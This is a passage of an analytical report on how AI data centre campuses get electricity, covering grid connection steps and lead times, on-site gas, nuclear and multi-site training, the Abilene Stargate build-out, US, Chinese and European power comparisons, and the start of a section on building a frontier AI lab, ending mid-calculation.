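A gigawatt campus uses about 7 TWh of electricity a year. Many countries could generate that much extra by running their existing power stations for longer, so the yearly energy is usually the easiest part of the supply to secure.

The campus also needs power in the hour of the year when supply is tightest, perhaps a windless winter evening when solar panels produce nothing and households are cooking. If every available power station is already running at full capacity then, a surplus in June doesn't help. In Alberta, Canada, data centre developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped connections at 1.2 GW.

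Even a country with spare power stations has to get the electricity to the site. The amount that a high-voltage line can carry is roughly:

power = √3 × voltage × current

√3 × 132,000 V × 1,000 A ≈ 230 MW

√3 × 400,000 V × 2,500 A ≈ 1,730 MW

Towns often get their power through lines of around 132,000 volts, while 400,000-volt lines connect whole regions. Grid operators want the supply to continue if any one line fails, so the campus would need six lines at 132,000 volts, including one spare, but only two at 400,000 volts. The nearest 400,000-volt lines may be far away or already full, however. The IEA located 21 very large AI data centres in the United States and found 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many will need far more power than the nearby city.

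### The steps, and how long each takes

The times below for transformers and gas turbines are the IEA's. The others are rough ranges for Europe and North America.

1. Choose a site (a few months). It needs to be near a strong point in the high-voltage network, with fibre links and, for on-site generation, a gas pipeline.
2. Apply for a grid connection (weeks, plus the wait in the queue). The application states how much power the campus needs and when, and usually comes with a deposit.
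3. Wait for the network studies (six months to two years). The grid operator simulates the network with the campus attached, including at peak demand and after the loss of a line. It then works out the necessary upgrades and who pays for them.
4. Get permits (one to four years). The campus, the power line and any generators may each need their own.
5. Build lines and substations (four to eight years for a new high-voltage line, including its permits, and about two for a substation).
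6. Obtain transformers and switchgear (two to three years for transformers). Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear cuts off a circuit when something goes wrong.
7. Secure generation (months for a contract with an existing power station, about five years for a new gas turbine).
8. Energise in stages (months to two years). The grid operator connects and tests one section at a time while the developer fills the buildings with servers.

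The studies and the new line largely determine how long a connection takes. Together they take about five to ten years, the same as the IEA's range for the whole connection. A site that needs no new line avoids most of the wait, so the choice of site probably matters more than anything the developer does afterwards.

Other steps can overlap. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the IEA lists special steel and skilled workers among their shortages. But the transformers for a gigawatt cost tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the price of a $27 billion campus, so a developer can afford to order them before it has its permits and resell them if the project fails. A public agency that may not buy equipment until it has final approval would lose two years by waiting.

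### Ways to gain time

Several of the costs and lead times in this table are rough estimates, because prices vary a lot between sites.

| Option | Lead time | Cost | Reliability | CO₂ emissions | Main limit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old industrial or power-station site | 1–3 years | low | same as the grid | same as the grid | few sites with a usable connection |
| Flexible connection | 1–3 years | a little lost computing, or a battery | full power except in agreed hours | same as the grid | grid operators' rules |
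| On-site gas | months for rented units, about 5 years for new large turbines | up to $220/MWh in the US | needs 30–70% extra capacity | about 450 kg/MWh | orders stretching to 2031 |
| Batteries | 1–2 years | about $1 billion for 4 hours at 1 GW | hours, not days | depends on the charging source | China makes nearly all the cells |
| Wind and solar with batteries | 2–5 years | competitive up to about 80% of demand | needs the grid or gas for the rest | near zero | land, permits, grid connections |
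| Existing nuclear plant | months for a contract, about 3 years for a restart | about $1.6 billion to restart 835 MW | about 90% of the year | near zero | few suitable plants |
| New reactor | around 2030 for the first small ones, 10 years or more for large ones | about $16,000/kW at the last US plant | about 90% of the year | near zero | small designs not yet in commercial use in the West |
| Training over several sites | that of a smaller connection | extra fibre, some lost efficiency | one failure need not stop every site | same as each site's supply | little experience at the largest scale |

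Old coal plants are attractive sites because they already have large grid connections and industrial zoning. *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes reserving such sites in Europe for data centres and setting a 180-day deadline for permits. It cites Greece, where developers are turning former lignite mines into data centres. The idea is good, but the connection still needs a study. The old plant supplied 1 GW to the region and the campus would draw 1 GW, so the network would have to handle a 2 GW change from when the plant was running.

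A flexible, or "non-firm", connection lets the grid operator cut the campus's supply when the network is under strain. In return, the campus gets connected sooner. The IEA encourages grid operators to explore this exchange in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Fifty hours of cuts a year would be only 0.6% of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users accepted cuts equal to 0.25% of their yearly energy use.

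A 4 gigawatt-hour battery would keep the whole campus running through cuts of up to four hours. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $1 billion, or about 4% of the cost of the campus. Accepting cuts helps much less if the local line is overloaded for thousands of hours a year, because no affordable battery can cover that. A developer should therefore ask how many hours of cuts to expect, and how long the longest would last, before accepting an earlier connection date.

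### On-site gas

A campus with its own gas plant can start operating before its grid connection is ready. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, where it put its Colossus data centre in a disused appliance factory and had the first accelerators running in about four months. According to the IEA, xAI deployed more than 400 MW of gas turbines at the site during 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection came into service, with 150 MW of batteries as backup.

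Matching the grid's reliability takes many spare turbines. Suppose that each turbine is available 95% of the time and that breakdowns are independent. Twenty turbines of 50 MW add up to exactly 1 GW, but the chance that all of them are available at once is only:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With 26 turbines (1.3 GW), the campus would be short of power for about two hours a year. Turbines of 300 MW are cheaper per kilowatt, but the campus would need seven of them (2.1 GW) to match that reliability, because each failure removes so much capacity. At the prices the IEA assumes, $2,500 per kilowatt for the small turbines and $1,450 for the large ones, the two plants cost about $3.3 billion and $3.0 billion, so the large turbines lose most of their price advantage. Both plants would need a second fuel to keep running during a break in the gas pipeline.

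The IEA finds that even with cheap gas and turbines available 95% of the time, on-site power costs more than large industrial users pay for grid electricity in much of the United States. Those users can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour in Texas and Louisiana. If the turbines are available only 85% of the time, on-site power costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour.

Companies can still have good reason to pay this. Seven terawatt-hours cost about $1 billion more a year at $200 per megawatt-hour than at $60, while servers standing idle for a year cost about $4.5 billion. The emissions are harder to justify. Burning gas releases about 53 kg of CO₂ per million British thermal units, and a turbine with 40% efficiency needs 8.5 million of these units for each megawatt-hour, so the campus would emit about 3 million tonnes a year.

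The turbine shortage makes it doubtful that on-site gas is faster, as the argument for it assumes. Orders and reservations at GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. By mid-2026 they had reached 116 GW and the company was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. On the IEA's figures, 116 GW is about two years of output from all the leading manufacturers combined.

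The pressure shows signs of easing. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that the three main makers are expanding production and that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is selling in the United States again. In October, GE Vernova's turbine orders slowed and the company agreed to buy a maker of high-voltage equipment for $9 billion, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. But slower new orders do not shorten the existing queue. A newcomer's best chance is probably to buy smaller engines or take over a reservation from a failed project.

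Many such projects may fail. Developers worldwide plan more than 100 GW of on-site gas capacity for data centres. The IEA tracked 50 GW of it with satellite images and found that, in February 2026, site preparation had not begun for three-quarters. About 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier. The IEA expects 15–27 GW by 2030, enough to meet only 9–20 GW of demand after allowing for spare turbines.

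### Nuclear and renewable supply

Buying the output of a running nuclear plant is quick. Amazon has a contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The contract adds no new electricity, so other users of the grid need a replacement for what Amazon takes. Restarting a closed reactor does add supply, but very few are in good enough condition. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a closed 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, which its owner aims to restart in 2027.

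New reactors will come too late for anyone who needs power this decade. The last two large reactors built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than ten years and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW. Technology companies have announced plans for 45 GW of small modular reactors, which would be assembled largely from standard factory-made parts, but the IEA expects the first commercial ones only around 2030.

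Contracts for wind and solar power are common, but many match a data centre's consumption only over a whole year, so the data centre may still run on gas-fired power from the grid at night. The IEA calculates that wind, solar and batteries can meet up to 80% of demand hour by hour at a similar cost to yearly matching, and that the price rises as the share approaches 100%. A campus supplied mainly by renewables therefore still needs a grid connection or its own generators for long dark, windless spells.

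### Training over several sites

Four sites of 250 MW are easier to connect than one of 1 GW. Three 132,000-volt lines, including a spare, could supply each site. Running models for users is easy to divide among sites, because separate groups of accelerators can handle separate requests. According to the IEA, this work already uses more energy than training.

Training is harder to split between sites because the accelerators must keep combining their results. If a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes 2 bytes per parameter, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A 10-terabit-per-second link takes 1.6 seconds to send that in one direction. That delay would be tolerable if each training step took 20 seconds, but far too long if it took one. Distance matters less than bandwidth, since light crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

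Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. This reduces the traffic between sites by a similar factor, but their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which may make training less effective.

Splitting a training run across sites slightly increases its electricity use. If accelerators spend 5% of their time waiting for other sites, the run needs about 5% more accelerator time, and a little less than 5% more energy because waiting chips draw less power. That is a small drawback if splitting the run avoids the need for a new high-voltage line. Still, the leading labs keep building gigawatt campuses, so they evidently prefer a single large site when they can get one.

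### Abilene, from the first substation to full power

The first building in Abilene was running eight months after OpenAI announced its Stargate project in January 2025, but work on the site had started well before the announcement. The dates and equipment figures in the table come from Epoch AI. Total demand adds cooling and losses to the equipment figures, at the ratio implied by the 1.2 GW that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives for the finished campus.

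| Date | Buildings running | Computing equipment | Total peak demand | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | – | – | 200 MW substation built |
| May 2024 | none, land clearing begins | – | – | substation expanded during the year |
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 150 MW | first substation; 5 of 10 gas turbines in place |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 300 MW | 1 GW substation nearly complete by January |
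| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 600 MW | on-site gas plant complete since about March |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 900 MW | 1 GW substation complete since about July |
| November 2026 (estimate) | 8 | 824 MW | 1,200 MW | grid and on-site gas |

Epoch AI considers the first substation large enough for two buildings. That may be true in winter, but the buildings' estimated peak of 300 MW suggests that they would need the gas plant or the larger substation on a hot Texas afternoon. Together, the two substations can supply the finished campus's 1.2 GW, so the gas plant, with about 360 MW, was probably most useful before the larger substation was ready and can now serve as backup.

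A building that looks finished may not be running. Satellite images from March 2026 showed the third and fourth buildings complete, but a month later Oracle said that only 200 MW was in operation. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) then pushed back the estimated dates for the rest of the campus, moving the last two buildings from July to November. Power and cooling problems also took the site offline for days at a time during the first winter, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

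OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but chose to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI's projections for the other large Stargate campuses give little sign that on-site gas is faster. Epoch AI expects two campuses with their own gas plants, in Texas and New Mexico, to finish in the last quarter of 2028, the same quarter as two campuses in Wisconsin and Michigan that will use the grid.

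### What usually goes wrong, and the early signs

Developers often apply for connections in several places and build in only one. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Speculative applications delay the serious ones because the grid operator has to study them all. A queue full of applicants with no land, customer or equipment on order is a sign of speculation. Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes large users pay for studies and disclose duplicate requests. Other grid operators now connect whichever project is ready first.

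Transformer delays are easy to predict. If delivery takes two and a half years, a campus due to start in January 2030 needs a confirmed place in a factory's schedule by mid-2027. A developer that can show a contract for its servers but not for its transformers is likely to be late.

Local opposition can stop a project that already has funding and electricity. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites. Residents worry about their electricity bills, noise and water. Opposition often first appears in crowded public meetings and proposals for a temporary ban, months before a permit decision. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres even though one of the Stargate sites is there.

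Permit disputes tend to begin when a project's schedule depends on an exemption. In Memphis, xAI ran its turbines without an air permit, arguing that they were temporary. Environmental lawyers counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in 2025 and threatened to sue, and in July the county issued a permit for 15. By then xAI had gained a year of computing, but a developer facing stricter enforcement could have suddenly lost its power supply.

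Load swings are a newer problem. Thousands of accelerators calculate and then pause together to exchange data, so their power use jumps up and down. The IEA describes a group of AI servers that went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A 50 MW gas turbine that can change its output by 25 MW per minute would take almost a minute to catch up. A battery covering the gap would have to react almost instantly but supply only about 0.2 megawatt-hours, roughly what three electric cars store.

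On a gigawatt campus, a swing of half the computing load would exceed 350 MW, like a mid-sized power station switching on and off. Software can smooth the swings by giving idle chips pointless calculations, but this wastes electricity. Batteries and capacitors smooth them better, but the developer has to plan for them. Two early signs of trouble are a connection agreement with no limit on how fast demand may change, and voltage disturbances when only the first building is running.

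## Electricity for AI in the United States, China and Europe

China's electricity demand grew by 503 TWh in 2025. A gigawatt campus using 7 TWh a year would equal about five days of that growth, about 20 days of growth in the United States, and more than six months of growth in Europe. The national figures come from *Global Electricity Review 2026*, by Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026) for Ember, an energy think tank.

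| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, 2025 | about 4,500 TWh | 10,573 TWh | 2,774 TWh |
| Growth in demand, 2025 | 131 TWh | 503 TWh | 13.5 TWh |
| Forecast growth, 2025–2030 | 420 TWh | 2,600 TWh | 300 TWh |
| Wind and solar capacity added, 2025 | under 38 GW of solar | 497 GW | about 80 GW |
| Extra output from wind and solar, 2025 | 98 TWh | 474 TWh | 48 TWh |
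| Data centre use, 2024 | about 185 TWh | about 100 TWh | 62–96 TWh |
| Data centre use, 2030 forecast | about 425 TWh | about 275 TWh | 105–168 TWh |
| Industrial electricity price | about $83/MWh | close to the American level | about twice the American level |
| Wait for a grid connection | 1–3 years on average, sometimes 7 | no comparable figure | 2–10 years |

Total generation in each place is within about 1% of demand. The demand growth forecasts come from the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, which counts Chinese demand more narrowly than Ember does. The American and Chinese data centre figures are based on the growth forecasts in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

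The European data centre figures are the least reliable in the table. The lower ones assume that Europe uses electricity in proportion to its 15% share of the world's data centre capacity, and that its use grows by 70%, the growth the IEA forecasts for capacity. The higher ones come from Ember's *Grids for data centres* and include the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. The world total is also uncertain. The IEA puts it at 485 TWh in 2025, while the Energy Institute, an industry body, puts it at 788 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. A comparison of one country's figure from the IEA with another's from the Energy Institute could be wrong by more than half.

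### China has more electricity than chips to use it

China added 497 GW of wind and solar capacity, but that figure overstates the gain because panels produce nothing at night and developers rushed to finish projects before less generous payment rules began in June 2025. The growth in wind and solar output is a better measure. It was 474 TWh, enough to run 68 one-gigawatt campuses for a year. Clean generation as a whole, including nuclear and hydropower, grew by 561 TWh, which was more than the growth in demand, so China burned less fossil fuel for electricity.

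China's coal plants fill in when wind and sunshine are weak. They have roughly 1,200 GW of capacity but generated 5,757 TWh in 2025, an average of 657 GW. Many are therefore partly idle for much of the year, so a new data centre can draw on them without waiting for a new power station.

Huawei's planned output for 2026, about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators, would barely affect this surplus. Suppose that each needs as much power as a B200, which is generous because it does only a third of the work:

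600,000 × 2.93 kW ≈ 1.8 GW

1.8 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 12 TWh a year

That equals about nine days of growth in China's electricity demand. Other Chinese companies make accelerators, and some foreign ones still reach China, but even ten times as many chips would use only a quarter of one year's growth.

Plentiful electricity helps China compensate for weaker chips by letting it run more of them to do the same work. It cannot make up for a shortage of SMIC's chips or of high-bandwidth memory. If the United States licensed very large sales of Nvidia's H200, or SMIC's yields rose sharply, China's data centres would use much more power. Even so, the IEA's forecast for Chinese data centres amounts to only about 7% of the expected growth in the country's electricity demand by 2030.

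The location of electricity supply matters more than the national total. China's "East Data, West Compute" programme, supported by a large fibre upgrade, moves data centres towards the western provinces, which have much of the country's wind and solar power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also reports that senior officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centres, and that developers have cancelled many projects. Cancellations can have many causes, but officials would be unlikely to worry about overbuilding if a lack of electricity were holding Chinese AI back.

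### Why electricity became a limit in the United States

The United States uses 13.1 MWh of electricity per person each year, about twice as much as Europe. Its difficulty is that demand has suddenly started growing much faster. Between 2015 and 2024, demand grew by an average of 0.6%, or roughly 25 TWh, a year. According to Ember, it grew by more than 130 TWh in 2024 and again in 2025. The IEA's growth estimates are lower, at 2.8% for 2024 and 2.1% for 2025, but still well above the 2015–2024 average.

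Power companies plan lines and power stations many years ahead. During a decade of nearly flat demand, they had little reason to build, and equipment makers had little reason to expand their factories. Data centres, which take one or two years to build, then brought new demand. The IEA expects them to add about 210 TWh to American demand by 2030, about half of the total growth and enough to supply 30 campuses of one gigawatt each.

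The United States still met its electricity needs in 2025. Additional solar and wind output covered about three-quarters of the growth in demand. When gas prices rose by 56%, power companies burned less gas and 13% more coal, so some older plants evidently had spare capacity. Peak capacity and grid connections are in shorter supply than total energy over the year. Batteries help meet peak demand, and Texas had more than 15 GW of them by September 2025, over 11 times as much as at the end of 2022. However, the federal government is reducing its support for wind and solar, the fastest-growing sources, and new gas turbines remain scarce.

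Developers still get grid connections sooner in the United States than in Europe's busiest cities. American connection queues average one to three years, though some last seven, according to IEA figures in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays*. Electricity limits American labs mainly because they want gigawatts within a year or two. European developers ask for less power, so fewer stalled projects in Europe would be poor evidence of a better grid.

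### Where Europe's "seven to ten years" comes from

Many reports state that a new data centre in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin waits an average of seven to ten years for a grid connection. Euronews (2026) took this figure from a report by the think tank Interface, which also gives a wait of up to 13 years in the most congested places. Both figures had already appeared in The Star's *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025), an article about Ember's study.

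For waiting times, Ember cites the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, an article by AVK-SEG, and several local reports. AVK-SEG sells power systems to data centres, so it benefits when customers expect a long wait for a grid connection. The IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) repeats the average without giving a source. Agora Energiewende's *How data centre flexibility can help solve Europe's grid bottleneck* (April 2026) describes the wait as "up to" seven to ten years, which is a maximum rather than an average.

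None of these publications cites connection records from grid operators. The figure is plausible for the worst locations. Amazon reports waits of up to seven years in Europe, and *Grid connection*, a guide from the law firm Slaughter and May, gives up to ten years for the most congested parts of the Netherlands. The figure is much less reliable as an average for five cities in five countries. A developer should ask the grid operator for a date at a particular substation and treat the published average only as a warning.

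### Regional differences within Europe

Europe used about 100 TWh less electricity in 2025 than in 2019, enough to supply nearly 15 one-gigawatt data-centre campuses. The IEA does not expect demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028. Some of the plants that once met this demand have closed, but Europe as a whole lacks grid connections in particular places much more than it lacks energy.

Dublin is the extreme case, with data centres using almost 80% of the city's electricity in 2023, compared with 33–42% in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt. Ireland responded with a de facto moratorium on new data centres in Dublin until 2028. In December 2025, the Irish regulator made an exception for data centres that provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

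In the Netherlands, more than 200 applicants were seeking a total of 38 GW of capacity on the national high-voltage grid in 2025, and another 14,000 were seeking 9 GW on regional networks. Some of these requests are probably speculative, as in Texas. The north has more spare capacity, though new factories and electric heating are gradually using it up.

Ember describes Frankfurt as effectively closed to new data centres until at least 2030. Yet the utility E.ON has said it is working to connect 6 GW of data centres in Germany by 2030, mostly around Frankfurt, according to S&P Global. Germany's data centres had a total load of only 4.26 GW in 2025. Both accounts can be true if E.ON is connecting companies that applied years ago and has no capacity left for new applicants. In that case, the cheapest way to get a data centre connected in Frankfurt may be to buy a project that already has a connection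 agreement.

Paris is an exception among the five markets. Ember calls the French grid relatively unconstrained and expects investment to continue at its present pace only in France. France also has electricity to spare, having exported about 90 TWh more than it imported in 2024. It looks like the strongest candidate for a developer who wants a gigawatt of low-carbon power in a large EU country.

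The Nordic countries prepared early for data centres. Denmark's grid operator was building substations for them by 2017, and Norway's grid operator is planning for data-centre demand to triple between 2022 and 2030. Businesses in Finland paid €0.09 per kilowatt-hour in the first half of 2026, the lowest price in the EU, according to Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026). But the Nordic electricity systems are small. Finland uses a little over 80 TWh a year, so a single one-gigawatt campus would add more than 8% to its demand, and parts of the Danish grid are already nearing capacity.

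Spain and Portugal have cheap power as well, at €0.13. Wholesale prices in Spain were below zero for 17% of the hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier, because solar farms produced more than the system could use. A data centre that runs all night gains little from this unless it buys batteries. A low price also does not mean that a site can start soon. Amazon says that projects in Spain and Italy with land and permits cannot get firm dates for their grid connections.

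Developers tend to claim spare grid capacity once they notice it. Belgium planned its network with data centres in mind, and applications surged as developers gave up on the Netherlands and Germany. Belgian grid operators are now working with the Flemish government on where to put new data centres.

### How the 2026 gas shock affected prices

From March 2026, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily cut off nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), gas prices in Europe reached their highest level since the crisis of 2022–2023. Wholesale electricity in the EU cost over 30% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, while the American price hardly changed.

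Gas produced only 16.7% of Europe's electricity in 2025, but gas plants often set the wholesale price, because the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all of them. A gas plant with 50% efficiency burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, so a rise of €10 per MWh in the gas price raises the electricity price by about €20 per MWh in those hours. Even buyers supplied by a wind farm pay the increase, unless a contract fixes their price.

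Businesses' electricity bills did not rise immediately with wholesale prices. Eurostat found that businesses paid an average of €0.18 per kilowatt-hour in the first half of 2026, 5.4% less than a year earlier. The shock began only in March, and many businesses buy at prices fixed months in advance, so later bills may reflect more of the increase. Household prices also fell, to €0.28 per kilowatt-hour, 2.2% less than in the previous half-year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU electricity prices ease in 2026 but remain elevated after energy crisis* (2026).

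New LNG plants, mainly in North America, have since eased the shortage. They improve Europe's supply but deepen its dependence on American gas, which has grown as Europe stops buying from Russia. The EU has banned all Russian gas imports from the end of 2027. Europe's AI data centres could then rely on the United States for the gas that generates part of their electricity, as well as for their accelerators.

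### What a price gap costs a gigawatt campus

Suppose that electricity costs €50 per megawatt-hour more at a European site than at an American one:

€50 × 7 million MWh = €350 million a year

The campus's servers cost about $4.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures. The land, buildings and electrical works cost about $8.6 billion in total. At an assumed 10% a year they add roughly $0.9 billion, which brings the yearly capital cost to $5.4 billion, or about €4.7 billion at $1.15 to the euro:

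€350 million ÷ €4.7 billion ≈ 7%

The IEA gives a higher capital cost for the most advanced AI data centres, $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt. Assuming the same split between servers and buildings, the electricity cost gap falls to 4–5% of the yearly capital cost, because electricity prices matter less when accelerators are more expensive.

Leaving a campus idle for one month would cost more than a year of the gap in electricity prices, so developers avoid slow grid connections. If a grid operator offers a connection date seven years away, they build somewhere else without comparing electricity prices.

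The common claim that expensive electricity explains Europe's lag in AI is therefore weak for the largest campuses. Europe's share of the world's data centre capacity fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024, and a cost difference of 4–7% seems too small to explain this. Ireland also fits the claim poorly. Its businesses pay €0.27 per kilowatt-hour, the highest price in the EU, yet data centres use a larger share of its electricity than in any other big European market. Data centre companies came for other reasons, such as low taxes, and stopped coming to Dublin when the grid had no spare capacity.

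Price can still affect which site a company chooses when two sites could start at the same time. Irish and Finnish business prices differ by €180 per megawatt-hour, which would come to €1.26 billion a year for the campus, or 27% of its capital cost. The real difference would be smaller, because these prices are for businesses that use 500 to 2,000 MWh a year, while a gigawatt campus uses thousands of times as much and would pay lower network charges. Price also matters more to companies that run older accelerators, since electricity becomes a larger part of their costs once they have paid for the chips.

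Expensive electricity harms some other industries far more than it harms AI. A smelter needs about 14 MWh to make a tonne of aluminium, so the same gap of €50 per MWh adds €700 to the cost of a tonne of metal that has typically sold for €2,000–3,000. No efficiency measure could offset that. The European Central Bank notes that high electricity prices also reduce households' purchasing power and make energy-intensive firms less competitive. Helping these households and firms is a stronger reason than AI for a government to want cheaper electricity.

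### European measures on grids and permits

EU law already requires faster permits for some renewable energy projects. The revised Renewable Energy Directive, in force since November 2023, gives authorities one year to decide on most onshore wind and solar projects in areas that governments have set aside for them, and two years elsewhere. Governments had until February 2026 to choose the set-aside areas. Enforcement is slow because the European Commission has to take a government that misses the deadline to court.

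The European Commission's Grids Package, proposed on 10 December 2025, includes a bill that would give the Commission a larger role in planning cross-border electricity networks. A second bill, a directive, would set deadlines for grid and storage permits and let some steps go ahead if an authority fails to answer in time. Neither becomes law until the European Parliament and the national governments adopt it, and the directive then needs national laws as well. A line that takes four to eight years to build would therefore gain little from the package before the 2030s.

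The package also contains guidance that could work sooner. It encourages grid operators to replace "first come, first served" with a queue that favours ready-to-build projects. The guidance has no legal force, but where national rules allow, grid operators can apply it without waiting for a new power line or a new EU law. This would help most in places with long queues, like the Netherlands.

In June 2026 the Commission followed with a roadmap on digitalisation and AI in energy, which covers the use of AI to run power systems and the connection of data centres to them. The roadmap is a policy statement and does not give developers a right to a connection. Before it appeared, Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, had asked the EU to harmonise connection procedures, give data centres stronger price incentives to be flexible, and include them in energy planning. Much of this depends on national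 regulators, whose decisions matter more to developers than announcements from Brussels because they approve connection rules and network charges.

### Households, industry and climate targets

Data centres are one of several sources of new electricity demand. Ember expects them to add 72 TWh to demand in Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, by 2030. Electric vehicles would add 67 TWh, and factories that switch from fuel to electricity would add 80 TWh. Connecting the projects that are ready first may favour data centres over both, because a hyperscaler can buy land and order transformers long before a small factory or a housing association can arrange a loan. Governments that do this will have to decide whether to reserve some capacity for other users.

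Whether a campus raises other customers' bills depends on how much new grid it needs. For example, a network that costs €1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh must charge €50 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. If a campus using 7 TWh a year connects without any new lines, the charge falls to €37. If the campus needs lines costing another €500 million a year and all customers share the bill, the charge rises to €56. The IEA similarly distinguishes between systems with spare supply and tight ones. Making the campus pay for its own lines would protect households from the increase, and the price-gap calculation suggests that its owner could afford to.

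European industry has a strong claim to help with electricity costs because it is already in decline. Industrial electricity use in the EU fell by about 6% in each of 2022 and 2023 and has barely recovered. EU state aid rules now let governments subsidise electricity for energy-intensive companies, bringing the price as low as €50 per megawatt-hour on half of a company's consumption. Extending this subsidy to AI campuses would be expensive and would probably attract few of them, since price is not their main obstacle.

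Europe has a climate advantage. A campus using 7 TWh a year would cause about 1.5 million tonnes of CO₂ a year in the EU, 2.7 million in the United States and 3.7 million in China, based on each grid's average emissions in 2025. The electricity added for the campus may be dirtier than average, because gas plants often supply extra demand. The EU caps total emissions from its power stations, so a new campus should mostly raise the price of emission permits rather than total emissions, and other electricity users would help pay that higher price.

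Flexible operation would ease several of these conflicts. Agora Energiewende and the consultancy Deloitte estimate that it could reduce data centres' contribution to peak demand by up to 45% in 2035 and avoid 4 GW of fossil-fuelled backup plants. A campus that agrees to cut its load on a few winter evenings leaves room on the same lines for heat pumps and factories. Grid operators can ask for this in new connection agreements now, but adding it to agreements they have already signed will be much harder.

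## Building a frontier AI lab, and how fast a newcomer can catch up

A newcomer can build a competitive AI lab faster than a leading-edge fab or a high-voltage power line. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 23 months later its Grok 3 model was close to the best available. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about 18 months after its founding, though the hedge fund behind it already owned about 10,000 accelerators. Both labs were well inside the three-year threshold for "hard to replicate". Keeping up with the leaders afterwards, and finding enough paying customers to fund that effort, have been much harder.

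### What a lab must assemble, in order

The times below are rough estimates for founders who are already well known in the field. Many of the steps overlap.

1. Capital (a few months). Investors mostly back people who have trained strong models before.
2. Accelerators under contract (three months to two years). Cloud companies usually want a commitment of several years for a large order.
3. Researchers and engineers (a year or more to hire a few hundred). DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors.
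4. Data (from the first day onwards). Engineers collect trillions of words of text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and buy or commission what is missing. Mistakes can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.
5. Training software (six months or more). It splits the model across thousands of accelerators and restarts the work after faults. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 accelerators, about one every three hours. At the same fault rate, 100,000 accelerators would stop every half hour.
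6. Experiments (about six months before the first large run, then continuously). Researchers train many small models to compare designs and mixtures of data, then predict how the best ones will perform at full size.
7. The large training run, or pretraining (two to six months). The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.
8. Reinforcement learning (one month to several). The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results.
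9. Evaluation and safety work (weeks to months). Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the lab retrains the model or adds safeguards.
10. Users and revenue. Customers pay for the next round, and their use of the model shows where it fails.

Labs track pretraining with a measure called loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Loss is often expressed as perplexity, which equals e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an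 assistant. A newcomer that is good at only one of the two stages will have a weak product.

### How much computing a training run takes

The amount of computing in a run is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is what a chip could do if it never had to wait for data, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. For 100,000 B200 accelerators running for 90 days at 35% utilisation:

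100,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The model's size gives a second estimate, because training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

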